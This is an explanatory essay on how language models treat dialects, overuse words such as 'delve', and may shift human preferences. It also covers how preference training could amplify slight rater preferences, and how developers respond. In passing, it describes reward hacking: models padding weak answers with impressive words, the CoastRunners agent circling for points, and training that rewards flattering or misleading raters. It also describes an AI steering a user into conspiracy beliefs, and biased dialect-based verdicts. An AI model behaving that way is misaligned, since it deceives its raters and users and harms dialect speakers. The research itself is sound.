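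A model that never writes in African American English isn't necessarily unfair to people who speak it, since many of them might dislike a chatbot that imitated them. The unfairness is clearer when a model gives these speakers worse help or rates their writing less favorably, and there is good evidence that models do the latter.

### Prejudice against dialects

Sociolinguists have long studied attitudes to accents by playing people recordings in two dialects and asking what the speakers are like. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted the method for 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They paired 2,019 tweets in African American English with versions in standard American English, so that "I be so happy" became "I am so happy". They put each text into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and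 measured the probability the model assigned to various words as the continuation. The prompts never mentioned race. The results were similar when the tweets in the two dialects differed in content.

The models linked African American English with words such as "lazy", "stupid" and "ignorant", and matched its speakers with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the defendant's text was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7 per cent of African American English speakers and 62.1 per cent of standard English speakers. For defendants who had committed murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7 per cent of African American English speakers and 22.8 per cent of standard English speakers. When the researchers asked directly about African Americans, GPT-4 gave only positive descriptions. Training on human feedback had improved what models wrote about race but made no clear difference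 to how they treated the dialect.

Those models are now old, but later studies have found the same kind of prejudice. For *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025), Bui, Holtermann and colleagues gave ten models pairs of Wikipedia passages, one in a regional dialect such as Bavarian and one in standard German. The models then recommended one writer for each of two jobs, such as psychiatrist and farmworker. In more than 95 per cent of its decisions, GPT-5 Mini recommended the dialect writer for the job that needed less education. Larger models were generally more biased than smaller ones from the same family.

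Bui and colleagues garbled about half the words in the standard passages to test whether the models were just treating unusual spelling as a sign of carelessness. For every trait except friendliness, the models showed more bias against dialect than against the garbled text. The forced choice is a more serious limitation. Because the model had to assign one writer to each job, the experiment shows the direction of its bias but not how often it would make such a judgement unprompted.

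Comparing texts side by side may also make the bias worse. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets on 12 traits, such as politeness and intelligence. When the models rated each tweet alone, most differences between the two versions were small to moderate. When they saw both versions together, the gaps generally grew, by about half on average for DeepSeek-V3, although some other versions of Llama showed weaker effects. This matters because an employer who uses a model to rank applicants is asking it to compare them. In the same study, training one model to give both versions the same score narrowed the gap for some traits but widened it for others.

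These studies answer the questions that Blodgett and colleagues ask. The people harmed are speakers of particular dialects. Models describe them in demeaning terms, which is a representational harm. Models would also give them worse jobs or harsher sentences, which would be an allocational harm if anyone acted on the output. This treatment is wrong because how someone conjugates "be" has no bearing on guilt or fitness for a job.

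### Does "delve" have anything in common with this?

In the dialect experiments, the message stays the same, but the model treats the speaker differently depending on their dialect. The overuse of "delve" does not fit this pattern, because the model uses the word with everyone. Even if it used "delve" with Indians and "examine" with Britons, the difference would be a social bias only if it put someone at a disadvantage.

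The causes also seem to differ. Overuse of words like "nuanced" appears mainly after the later stages of training. Prejudice against African American English was about as strong in GPT-3, which was not trained on human feedback, as in GPT-3.5, which was. Hofmann and colleagues think this prejudice comes from the web text that models first learn from, which includes parodies of the dialect.

Some readers' reaction to "delve" is the closest parallel to dialect prejudice. A teacher who decides that a student cheated because her essay contains "delve" is judging the student by the form of her words. If people from some countries used the word more often before chatbots existed, the suspicion would fall more heavily on them. The evidence that they did is mixed. Ugwuanyi's count in online news points to such differences, but Juzek and Ward found no variety of English in which AI-associated words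 were especially common. However, most of their samples had only about a million words each, so "delve" might appear only once or twice in a sample.

Even if the suspicion falls unequally, the readers are the ones who treat people unfairly. The model is partly responsible, since it made an ordinary word look suspicious, but that isn't enough to make its word choice a social bias. Otherwise the same word choice could become a social bias, or stop being one, just because teachers changed their beliefs. An AI detector that flags "delve" is different, because the detector itself makes the unfair judgement. Juzek warns against using word lists to decide who wrote a text, partly because this could stigmatise non-native speakers.

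### When an effect on speech would be a bias

The biases discussed so far are in what models write or how they judge people. A model's effect on how people talk could also be biased. In the statistical sense, the effect only has to shift speech consistently in one direction from what people would otherwise have said. The early rise of "delve" in science podcasts probably qualifies.

For the effect to be a social bias, four further conditions seem reasonable:

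1. The model changes what people say or write for themselves, or how they treat one another's language. A change in text that the model wrote isn't enough.
2. The burden of the change falls more heavily on one group than on others.
3. The burden is a real harm, such as lost opportunities, lost respect or pressure to give up a valued way of speaking.
4. Nothing justifies placing that burden on the group.

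The second condition is about burdens because the same change can be much harder on some people than on others. If everyone moved towards standard American English, people who already spoke it would have nothing to learn or give up. The fourth condition is needed because some unequal burdens are acceptable. Pilots have to learn fixed English phrases for talking to air traffic controllers, which is harder for some than for others, but using them prevents accidents.

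The spread of "delve" in podcasts meets the first condition but not the second, since no group is known to have lost anything from it. The experiment with Indian and American writers comes closer to meeting the second, but it didn't establish the first because it only covered writing done with the AI's suggestions.

Blodgett and colleagues describe a case that could meet all four. If a program keeps marking tweets in African American English as offensive, people who speak it may start to avoid it online so that their posts stay up. Others will then see less of the dialect and may come to think worse of it. A chatbot could have the same effect by "correcting" the dialect in every draft, although no single correction would demean anyone.

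It is not known whether AI is changing how speakers of African American English use language. The dialect experiments measured how models judge speakers, not whether speakers changed. A direct test would give these speakers a writing assistant for several months. The assistant would correct the dialect for a randomly chosen half and leave it alone for the rest. Researchers would then compare how the two groups wrote to their friends without the assistant.

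## When a model's effect on speech counts as misalignment

Calling a model biased requires a text to compare it with or a group that it treats unfairly, whereas calling it misaligned requires naming people whose wishes, interests or values it ought to serve. Juzek and Ward (2025) call a model misaligned for a group when its output does not match that group's opinions, values or expectations.

On this definition, a model is misaligned only relative to particular people. An abstract full of "underscores" may please the rater who picked it but annoy the editor who receives it. The parts of the definition can also conflict. By 2025 many readers expected a chatbot to write "delve" and disliked it when it did, so the model matched their expectations but not their tastes.

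### Six things a model could serve

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) divides alignment into a technical part, how to make a system reliably do what it should, and a normative part, what it should do. Gabriel considers six answers to the normative question. The table applies them to an assistant that a kidney researcher has asked to "make this abstract clearer".

| The assistant serves her | It does | What could go wrong |
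|---|---|---|
| Instructions | what she says | It cuts "may" because the sentence is clearer without it |
| Expressed intentions | what she means | She means to overstate her result |
| Revealed preferences | what her behaviour suggests she prefers | She accepts its edits only because she is in a hurry |
| Informed preferences | what she would want if she were rational and knew the facts | She knows the facts and still wants to overstate her result |
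| Interests | what is good for her | Overstating the result might help her career |
| Values | what it morally ought to do, as she or her society defines it | People disagree about how cautious a paper should be |

Learning from human feedback is closest to serving revealed preferences, because developers infer raters' preferences from their choices. Gabriel gives three reasons to distrust such preferences. People sometimes choose things that harm them. They also have preferences about how others should behave, and a system that acted on these could restrict other people's freedom. Finally, people adapt their preferences to what they can get. The economist Amartya Sen observed that someone who has had few opportunities may be reconciled to having little. Similarly, an author whose editors have always rejected her Nigerian English might come to prefer an assistant that removes it, but her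 preference would be poor evidence that the assistant serves her well.

Gabriel prefers moral principles that combine several of these goals, for example by letting people direct a system as they like unless this harms others. Since people disagree about morality, the main task is to find a fair way to choose the principles. Gabriel also warns that studying what people already do or believe is not enough to work out what a system ought to do. Even with a perfect survey of how many people like "delve", we would still have to decide whose preferences should count.

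The choice among the six goals hardly matters for "delve", where little is at stake except taste. It matters a great deal for "may", because a patient has an interest in an accurate abstract, whatever its author prefers.

### Did raters cause the overuse?

If models overuse certain words because raters like them, the models are aligned with at least one group of people. In their first study, Juzek and Ward considered training text, model design, the choice of algorithms and human feedback as possible causes of the overuse. They found no evidence for the first three.

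They found some indirect evidence that the later stages of training are responsible for ChatGPT's favourite words. They ran 10,000 human abstracts and ChatGPT's rewrites of them through two versions of Meta's Llama 2, and measured per-word entropy, or how unpredictable the text was to each model. In the base model, entropy was slightly higher for ChatGPT's abstracts than for the human ones (1.633 against 1.616). In the chat model, which had been through fine-tuning and human feedback, it was clearly lower (0.886 against 1.051). Both versions have the same architecture, so the difference probably comes from the later training. But it may reflect other features of ChatGPT's style rather than its favourite words.

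The first study also included an experiment with 201 people in India, who chose between abstracts with and without AI-associated words. Exclusions left only 607 usable ratings of the relevant pairs. Participants slightly preferred the abstracts without the words, but the difference was not statistically significant, and it seemed to come from abstracts that opened with "delve". The method also put the words at a disadvantage, because the researchers had told ChatGPT to include particular words, and "surpasses" reads badly when forced into an abstract that doesn't claim to outdo anything.

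For the 2025 experiment, Juzek and Ward found a better way to make the pairs:

1. They reduced 50 real abstracts to keywords and had the later-trained version of Llama 3.2 write 500 abstracts from each set.
2. They discarded any that contained one of the 21 best-known AI words, such as "delve", since participants might recognise these.
3. They scored the rest by how many words they contained that this version used more than the base version, giving more weight to words with a larger increase.
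4. They chose 30 pairs of similar length whose scores differed most. The high-scoring abstracts averaged 7.2 and the low-scoring ones 1.7.

The researchers wanted participants who resembled real raters, so they recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South where English is official or widely used. Nine in ten were from Africa. The researchers excluded nearly half of the recruits for failing the attention checks, answering too fast or finishing too few items, which left 4,039 ratings. The remaining raters chose the high-scoring abstract 52.4 per cent of the time.

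The researchers call this preference highly significant, but their main test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, although they came from 213 people who judged the same 30 pairs. A second analysis accounted for this, but it tested whether the share of ratings favouring the words differed from zero, rather than from the 50 per cent that would indicate no preference. Its published figures (an estimate of 0.524 and a z-score of 33.2) imply a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 49 to 55 per cent. The experiment is therefore compatible with either a small preference for the words or none.

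One result doesn't fit the theory well. "Nuanced" increased more than any other word between the two versions of Llama. But participants chose the high-scoring abstract only 46.6 per cent of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5 per cent for the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that people may have begun to associate the word with AI. If so, the experiment can't show how raters reacted to the word a few years earlier.

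Raters' preferences may also lead models to overuse certain phrases. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, studied the phrase "rather than" in papers on language technology. They found that raters favoured answers containing it, as did reward models, which developers train to predict raters' choices. The researchers conjecture that training on such choices made models overuse the phrase. But the raters' preference shows only that this training could have had that effect, and telling models to be honest also made them use the phrase more.

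*Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) examines a related habit, in which a model brings up a description only to correct it ("not just a tool, but a revolution"). It calls raters' rankings "probably the decisive" source of this habit, but also attributes it to advertising copy and motivational posts in models' training text. Its empirical support for the role of rankings comes from Juzek and Ward's first study, so it adds little independent evidence. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) compared 13 models with human writing and found that each differed on at least 15 of 24 features of style. Instruction-tuned and commercial models differed from human writing no less than the others did, so feedback is unlikely to explain everything odd about models' prose.

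There is good evidence that the later stages of training make models use certain words more. Raters' choices are a plausible reason, but nobody has shown that they are the main one.

### How a slight preference could grow

Training can turn a preference as slight as 52.4 per cent into a large difference in output, as a standard model of the process shows.

The Bradley-Terry model, which developers commonly use to interpret raters' choices, gives each answer a reward *r*. The probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

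P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*_A − *r*_B)))

For a preference of 52.4 per cent, the gap between the rewards is ln(0.524 / 0.476), or about 0.096.

Training then seeks a high average reward, minus a penalty for departing from the reference model, which is the model as it was before this stage. The penalty has a weight, β. The best possible result is a model that gives each answer a probability proportional to

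(probability in the reference model) × exp(*r* / β)

So the odds of A against B grow by a factor of exp(0.096 / β). The smaller the penalty, the more the preference grows. Suppose that the reference model, when choosing between the two versions, wrote the one with more of the favoured words 10 per cent of the time:

| β | Odds multiply by | Share with more favoured words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 11% |
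| 0.1 | 2.6 | 23% |
| 0.05 | 6.8 | 43% |

A second round of training at β = 0.1, with the model from the first round as the new reference, would also bring the factor to 6.8.

This calculation illustrates the mechanism but does not estimate what happened to any real model. It assumes that raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, that the reward captures them exactly, that training reaches the best possible result, and that the real raters shared the participants' preference. The result is also very sensitive to the size of that preference. Across the range of roughly 49 to 55 per cent, the factor at β = 0.1 rises from about 0.8, a slight fall in use, to about 9.

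The 52.4 per cent also applies to abstracts that differ in many words, so the effect of any single word could be much smaller. "Nuanced" became more than eighty times as common between the two versions of Llama. With β = 0.1, that increase would require about 61 per cent of raters to prefer an answer because of that one word, which seems unlikely.

Still, the mechanism shows how a model can follow raters' preferences and yet produce writing that none of them would choose. If people are almost evenly split between two styles, a model trained for the highest reward may strongly favour the slightly more popular one, even though reflecting their preferences faithfully would mean using both about equally.

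Repetition causes a further problem. A rater comparing two answers may reasonably like a phrase that appears once in one of them, but she never has to read it over and over. Zamaraeva and colleagues think this is what happened with "rather than". Its rate in papers on language technology rose from 0.13 per thousand words in 2019 to 0.99 in 2026. Two of the researchers, who did not know where each example came from, found almost none of the 2019 uses annoying and about one in ten of the 2026 uses. They seldom agreed on which ones, but each found at least one annoying use in about half of the 2026 papers. Both already found the phrase irritating, so they are hardly typical readers. But the result shows how a phrase that is acceptable nine times out of ten can spoil a whole paper, which a comparison of two short answers would not reveal.

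### Why raters might like these words

The best-known conjecture is that raters favour words from their own varieties of English, such as Nigerian English. Juzek and Ward's search of different varieties did not support this, although their samples were small. The 2025 experiment cannot test it because it had no comparison group from Britain or the United States, and Americans might have made the same choices.

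Juzek and Ward offer two other explanations. Raters tend to be young, and nearly all the words were already becoming more common, so models may have picked up the preferences of a younger generation and spread them faster than usual. Or the task itself may be responsible. Someone skimming unfamiliar text for low pay may treat words like "intricate" as a sign of quality, because judging the content would take much longer.

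Whether the model is misaligned depends on which explanation is right. If raters like the words, the model has learned a real preference. If they use the words as a shortcut, they want a good answer, and the model has learned to produce something that merely looks like one. A model that adds "intricate" to a weak answer would then be misaligned even with the raters who rewarded it. Gabriel describes a similar failure in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where an AI system trained to maximise its score went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

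Evidence from other languages does not show whether dialect, age or haste guided the raters. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* reasons that if models' word preferences arise in later training, and that training uses mostly English data, the words they overuse in other languages should be translations of the English ones or similarly formal words. The widespread overuse of verbs meaning "emphasise" fits this prediction, but it would fit whichever of the three guided the raters.

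### Whose preferences should count?

*The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) observes that alignment research has tended to consider a single person operating a system. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) asks whether developers should also consider people other than the user. When a model affects language, at least four groups could have a claim to be considered.

Raters have influence, but their tastes probably do not deserve special authority. Their job is to say which of two answers is better, and nobody asks them how English should change. Their choices are therefore better treated as evidence about the quality of answers than as votes on that question.

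Users have a stronger claim over the text they request. If a user asks for plain prose and gets "underscore" in every paragraph, the model has failed that user, even if many raters liked the word. But users want different things, so one user's preference is weak evidence of what a model should write for another.

Readers have to read what the model writes, even though they didn't choose it. It helps to separate their tastes from their interests. A reader who dislikes "delve" in other people's writing has a preference about how others should behave, and Gabriel warns against counting such preferences automatically. A patient who needs to know whether a drug works has an interest in accuracy, which should count even if she never notices the wording.

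Later speakers, including people not yet born, have no preferences about today's models, and the language they grow up with will partly shape the preferences they develop. Gabriel argues that concern for future people should rest on their own moral importance, since present people may not care enough about them. It is hard to predict which words they will like, but they will presumably need ways to distinguish what is certain from what is likely.

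Critics who say models fail "people" by overusing "delve" often overlook these differences. Juzek and Ward point out that most criticism of the word, and most research on it, comes from the Global North, while raters typically live in the Global South. Linguistic influence used to flow mainly from richer countries to poorer ones, but workers in poorer countries may now be influencing the English produced by a technology used worldwide. A critic in London who calls the result misaligned may only mean that it differs from the English used there, and she would need a reason why her preferences should take priority over those of a rater in Nairobi.

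This is a good objection to treating the critics' taste as everybody's, but it doesn't show that the overuse is a victory for the Global South. As Juzek and Ward note, the raters are economically precarious and have this influence without holding power. Developers choose the tasks, write the instructions and decide how to use the answers. The participants in the experiment didn't all share one taste either, since nearly half of their choices went the other way. A model that strongly favours one style therefore overrides the preferences of many people in the countries whose influence it supposedly reflects.

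### "Not rooted in natural human usage"

Anderson and colleagues suggest that a change in language may be little cause for concern if human preferences are driving it, as in ordinary language change. They see model misalignment when the language that AI favours reflects preferences "not rooted in natural human usage".

If human raters' choices made "delve" common, then human preferences drove the change, and by this criterion it should cause little concern. Yet Anderson and colleagues name learning from human feedback as the likely source of the misalignment, though they acknowledge that the term "misalignment" is ambiguous in such a case.

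People usually pick up words by hearing friends, colleagues and people they admire, not through a rater's choice between two abstracts on a screen. One could therefore defend the criterion by stressing the word "natural". But an unusual process need not have a bad result. Some spelling reforms devised by committees have made words easier to spell.

The criterion also fails as a general guide to which changes should worry us. Human preferences can drive harmful changes, such as the spread of an insulting name. And if a programming error made a chatbot say "sofa" instead of "couch", and millions of people copied it, nobody would be worse off, even though the preference had no human origin.

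A model's language can still diverge from what people want. Training might exaggerate a slight preference until the output no longer resembles anyone's usage, or it might reward a phrase that people like once and hate by the hundredth time. In both cases the language originates in human preferences, but people get more of it than those preferences support. A more useful test would therefore be whether the people the model should serve would accept its habits after seeing them at full scale, regardless of whether the habits began with a human.

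### When people come to like what the model does

Preferences can also change because of the model. Suppose readers dislike "underscore" at first, see it every day for five years, and end up finding papers without it amateurish. The model would then match their preferences without having changed.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this kind of problem mathematically. Ordinary training methods assume that a person's preferences are fixed. In the paper's framework, preferences can change over time, and the AI's actions can affect how they change. The AI counts as influencing someone if her preferences develop differently than they would have if it had done nothing.

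In one example, an AI system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob rates this at −100 at first, but at +100 once he has become a conspiracy theorist. A system that maximises the total of his moment-to-moment ratings will convert him if it has at least three steps in which to act, because the later gains outweigh the initial loss.

The same arithmetic applies to style. Suppose a writer uses an assistant for five years. By her original taste, a year of plain style is worth 1 and a year of the assistant's style is worth −1. After one year of the assistant's style, her taste changes and she rates it at 2. Without the assistant, her taste would have stayed the same. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the verdict depends on which taste does the judging:

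| Each year judged by | Assistant keeps her plain style | Assistant uses its own style |
|---|---|---|
| Her taste at the time | 5 | 7 |
| Her taste at the end | 5 | 10 |
| Her taste at the start | 5 | −5 |

Her original taste doesn't automatically decide the matter just because the assistant produced the later one. The mathematics can't show which changes are legitimate, since the same numbers could fit a student who finds academic English stiff, practises it for a year and is then glad to have learned it. If her tutor had gone by the student's original taste, she would never have had the chance. Carroll and colleagues likewise point out that a different story with the same numbers as Bob's case can make the influence seem desirable.

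They compare eight ways of choosing whose preferences count, and find that each either permits objectionable influence or is too cautious. The most cautious rule allows an AI to act only if every version of the person, before and after any change, would consider the result at least as good as if the AI had done nothing. Under that rule, the assistant in the example could never use its own style, even for the student.

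Carroll and colleagues see standard feedback training as similar to judging by a person's final taste, because raters judge an answer after reading it. Such training could reward a model for flattering or misleading a rater. It is much less likely to reward slow changes in the public's vocabulary, since a rater judges one answer at a time and isn't the person whose taste changes over five years. If people come to like a model's words, this is probably a side effect of exposure rather than something training encouraged.

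In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) agree that the cautious rule would often recommend doing nothing. They argue that AI will inevitably influence preferences, so developers should govern how it does. A system that only satisfies preferences can't be distinguished from one that gets people to want what it offers. They therefore propose several limits on acceptable influence. One, which they call reflective endorsement, is that the person should not look back and wish that things had gone differently.

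As they define it, however, this test relies on the person's preferences at the end of the process. The writer in the example would pass it with enthusiasm, and so would Bob. Kanwal and Tran intend other limits, including protection against manipulation, to deal with such cases, but then the outcome depends mostly on those limits rather than on the test. For word choice, the test would be more informative if the writer first learned how she had acquired her taste and compared her abstracts with plainer ones. If she still preferred "underscore", it would be hard to say that the model had wronged her.

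Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, show that a close match between a person and an AI system can hide a growing problem. In their mathematical model, the surroundings to which a person needs to adapt change at a steady speed *v*. The person adapts at a rate *w*. Her assistant updates its picture of her values at a rate λ, and its influence pulls her towards that picture with strength α. In the long run, the distances settle at

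person to surroundings: *v*(α + λ) / (λ*w*)

person to assistant: *v* / λ

Only the first distance depends on α. With the researchers' default values (*v* = 0.002, *w* = 0.05 and λ = 0.1), the results for one person are:

| Strength of influence (α) | Person to surroundings | Person to assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.02 |

If the assistant's influence is stronger, the person falls much further behind her surroundings, but she and the assistant match as closely as ever, so she has no reason to stop using it. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

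The result depends on the assumptions that the assistant pulls people towards their past values and that their surroundings determine which values would serve them best. Vocabulary has no such external standard, since nothing in the world makes "examine" more correct than "delve", but claims can be checked against evidence. If an author and her assistant both come to prefer "reduces" to "may reduce", they can agree completely while moving away from what the evidence supports.

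### Misaligned output and misaligned effect

Much of the confusion comes from using "misalignment" both for what a model writes and for what happens to people's language afterwards. Output is misaligned if it fails the people the model should serve when it answers. An effect on speech is misaligned if the model makes people talk or write differently than they would have without it, in a way that goes against preferences, interests or values it ought to serve. This judgement must not rest only on preferences that the model itself produced, to avoid the problem of the moving target.

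Misalignment and a bad effect on human language can occur separately. A chatbot that ignores a request to stop writing "delve" produces misaligned output, whether or not anybody copies the word. Formal cover letters from a chatbot might help each applicant who asked for one, but the overall effect could be bad if applicants began to write that way on their own and all sounded the same.

Whether the effect of these letters counts as misalignment depends on whom the model should serve. If it should serve only its user, then it did its job, and the loss of variety is a social problem that, like traffic, arises even though each person gets what they want. If it should also serve other applicants and employers, the effect is misaligned. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* leans towards the broader view, because a system can follow instructions and preferences and still contribute to a bad outcome.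 That seems right for a system with hundreds of millions of users, but it makes misalignment a judgement about society, which testing individual answers could not establish.

By these definitions, the overuse of "delve" was misaligned output for users who disliked it, though a minor fault. Its effect on speech is harder to classify. The podcast evidence suggests that ChatGPT changed how some people talked for a while. Some of them may have dropped the word when they noticed it, which would suggest that they had never wanted it. The effect was slightly misaligned for them, though easy to correct, and not misaligned for people who liked the word and kept it.

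A change from "may reduce" to "reduces" would be a much clearer case of misalignment. Suppose researchers who had used an assistant for years began to leave out "may" in their own drafts, even when the evidence was weak. Patients would have reason to object even if every author preferred the stronger sentence and every editor expected it. The editing experiments don't show this happening, because they examined text that models revised, not what the writers wrote afterward.

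## Whether developers and publishers should intervene

If an assistant did lead researchers to leave "may" out of their own drafts, its developer could retrain it, journals could check for missing hedges, or everyone could wait to see whether researchers start using the word again. We can't choose among these just by knowing that the effect is bad, because a remedy can do harm too. For example, a developer that can stop its model from deleting "may" can also make it avoid words the developer merely dislikes.

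### Changes developers have already made

Developers often change their models' wording. Yakura and colleagues had successive OpenAI models edit preprint abstracts from before ChatGPT, then compared how many contained "delve" before and after editing. If a share *p* of abstracts contain a word, its odds are *p* / (1 − *p*), and the odds ratio is the odds after editing divided by the odds before. The last column shows what each ratio would mean if one original abstract in 1,000 contained "delve".

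| Model | Odds ratio for "delve" | Edited abstracts with the word |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | about 380 | 28% |
| GPT-4-turbo | about 100 | 9% |
| GPT-4o | about 40 | 4% |
| GPT-5 | about 0.7 | 0.07% |

OpenAI may have been reacting to publicity about the word, as Yakura and colleagues believe, but the figures would look the same if the decline were a side effect of new training data. The decline of one word also doesn't mean that models overuse words less in general. *Beyond Via* (2026) reports that newer models have stopped using "delve" and "intricate", but all the models it compared except GPT-5 Nano strongly favour "furthermore".

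Other changes were certainly deliberate. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update in March 2026 cut teaser phrases such as "If you want…", and another that month reduced unnecessary caveats in response to user feedback. Anthropic makes such changes through its system prompt, the instructions it places before every conversation in its own apps. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) tells the model to keep caveats brief and to avoid "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward", because such words "come off as disingenuous". *comparing system prompts across claude versions* (2025) suggests that instructions like these are often temporary fixes, which the developer drops once it has trained the next model to behave that way.

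Few people will miss the teasers, but a user who finds caveats tedious in a recipe may need them in a medical abstract. Although nobody has shown that these updates made models remove hedges when editing papers, developers would need to check, because behavior learned in one setting can appear in another.

### Where the goblins came from

The best-documented example of this is a habit that OpenAI created by accident. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company's models began to fill their metaphors with small creatures. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent. The increase was concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for the chatbot. Nerdy responses made up 2.5 per cent of all responses but contained 66.7 per cent of the mentions of "goblin", so they used the word about 78 times as often as other responses.

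OpenAI traced the habit to a reward it had used to train that personality. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets it checked, the reward gave higher scores to answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" than to other answers to the same problem. OpenAI applied the reward only to the Nerdy personality, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without that personality. Some of the models' answers then went into later training data, which reinforced the habit.

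OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 was already in training, so the company had to add an instruction against mentioning goblins to its coding tool. It also published a command for users who wanted to remove that instruction.

This was about as uncontroversial as an intervention in language can be, because OpenAI had caused the habit, nobody had asked for it, and users could override the fix. The investigation also shows that a developer can find the source of a verbal habit. An outside researcher could have counted the mentions of goblins but would have had no access to the reward that produced them.

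### What developers' policies cover

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave, including their personality and style, and ranks instructions by authority. Users can't override the highest level, which deals mainly with serious harm. The lowest level consists of defaults that users can override implicitly. For example, asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate lifts the default against swearing. A request for plain prose should likewise outrank the model's usual style. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, describe tests of how well models follow the document. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet follow it fully.

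The *Model Spec* also rules out using models to manipulate people on a large scale or undermine human autonomy. This would cover a secret campaign to change how people talk about immigration, but not the unplanned spread of "delve". OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it wants more people to help shape AI and doesn't want a few people to control it. Users who can adjust a chatbot's tone have some control over their own conversations, but no say in the default everybody else gets.

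Anthropic comes closer to addressing the problem in its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026. It asks the model to remember that it talks with so many people that nudging them towards its own views could have an outsized effect on society. It is also concerned about people's views becoming more alike. But a model could avoid influencing anyone's opinions and still make everyone write alike.

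These documents make it easier to hold developers to account, though only for what they publish. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) praises Anthropic for releasing its prompts but finds that important parts remain unpublished.

### Choosing raters is a language policy

Juzek and Ward leave open whether developers should reduce word overuse, because the answer depends on whose preferences models should reflect. Developers who want to reduce it could recruit a wider range of raters or adjust the feedback data after collecting it.

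Suppose raters in one country choose the answer with "underscore" 56 per cent of the time, and raters in another choose it 46 per cent of the time. If each country supplies half of the ratings, raters choose that answer 51 per cent of the time overall. To get 50 per cent, the developer would have to take 40 per cent of its ratings from the first country and 60 per cent from the second. Whoever sets these proportions influences how often the model writes "underscore", including a developer that hires wherever labour is cheapest without thinking about language.

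Even if ratings no longer raised or lowered how often the model used the word, the result wouldn't be neutral. The model would tend to keep the rate it learned from its training text, which overrepresents formal British and American English.

**More diverse raters** would still give more people a say in how models write, but developers would have to recruit and pay the raters and check their work. If raters reward the word "intricate" because they are in a hurry, raters from ten more countries would probably do the same under the same conditions. In that case, more time and better pay might help more than diversity. A mixed group might also favour bland answers that nobody strongly dislikes.

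**Rebalancing the data** is cheaper because the developer already has the ratings. In 1,000 comparisons where only one answer contains "underscore", raters might choose that answer 540 times. If the developer discards 80 of those 540 comparisons, the answer with the word wins 460 times and loses 460 times, so the word no longer predicts the choice. But raters may have liked those answers for a good reason, such as a clear conclusion, and the developer would then also be discarding evidence about clarity.

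### Banning words, or copying the user's

**Suppressing listed words** is the quickest remedy. A developer can forbid them in the system prompt, filter them from training data or lower their probability as the model writes. But a list also catches legitimate uses. When OpenAI looked for other creatures its models overused, it found raccoons, trolls and pigeons, but most mentions of frogs were appropriate. Juzek and Ward's automatic method flagged "radar" because several of the abstracts they used were about radar. A ban may also just replace one overused word with another, and it doesn't restore a "may" that the model left out.

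**Matching the user's own style** avoids choosing one vocabulary for everybody. OpenAI and Anthropic both let users adjust how their chatbots write. A more ambitious tool could learn from a user's earlier work, which should preserve some of the variety that a shared model would remove. Storing this writing raises privacy concerns, however, and the samples would have to date from before the user started using the assistant, or it might learn habits the user had picked up from it.

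Matching a writer's style doesn't always give readers what they need. If a researcher habitually overstates her results, an assistant that matches her style will overstate them too. A better default for editing would be to keep the writer's wording and the strength of her claims unless she asks for a change, and to point out claims that seem too strong instead of silently rewriting them.

**Publishing audits of word preferences** would let outsiders see which words a model favors before anyone decides whether to change it. Juzek has shown this is practical by producing ranked lists of overused words in 34 languages. A developer could also compare its model before and after each stage of training. When Juzek and Ward did their study, Meta was the only major developer that had released both versions they needed.

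An audit would have to be repeated for each release because the marker words change between model generations. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* also considers this possibility for Korean. The audit should include words that models avoid, particularly those that express uncertainty. The main risks are that teachers would use the word lists to accuse students of cheating and that developers would fix only the listed words. Still, an audit needs less justification than a ban because it doesn't dictate which words anyone uses.

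### Turning down "not X but Y"

Sentence patterns are harder to correct than single words. In *Artificial Epanorthosis*, Federico Boggia tries to reduce one that many readers associate with chatbots, as in "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation." Boggia aims to make the pattern as common as it is in human writing of the same kind, rather than eliminate it.

Boggia divides a model's rate by the human rate, so a score of 1 means they match. In English speeches, three Claude models used the pattern 33.5 times per 10,000 words, compared with 14.9 for people, a score of about 2.2. In informal answers to questions, the models scored about 0.2, so a general ban on the pattern would move those answers further from human usage. Both differences are uncertain, because neither would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for testing seven genres. The human speeches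 were also by people like Lincoln and Jefferson, so some of the gap in speeches may reflect when they spoke.

The simplest remedy was one extra line in the prompt telling the models to avoid the pattern. In Italian, it cut the average rate from 39.6 to 10.9 in speeches and from 56.9 to 17.2 in argumentative essays, near the human rates of about 14 and 12. But none of the individual models seems to have been close to the human rate. The two larger models stopped using the pattern altogether, while the smallest only halved its use.

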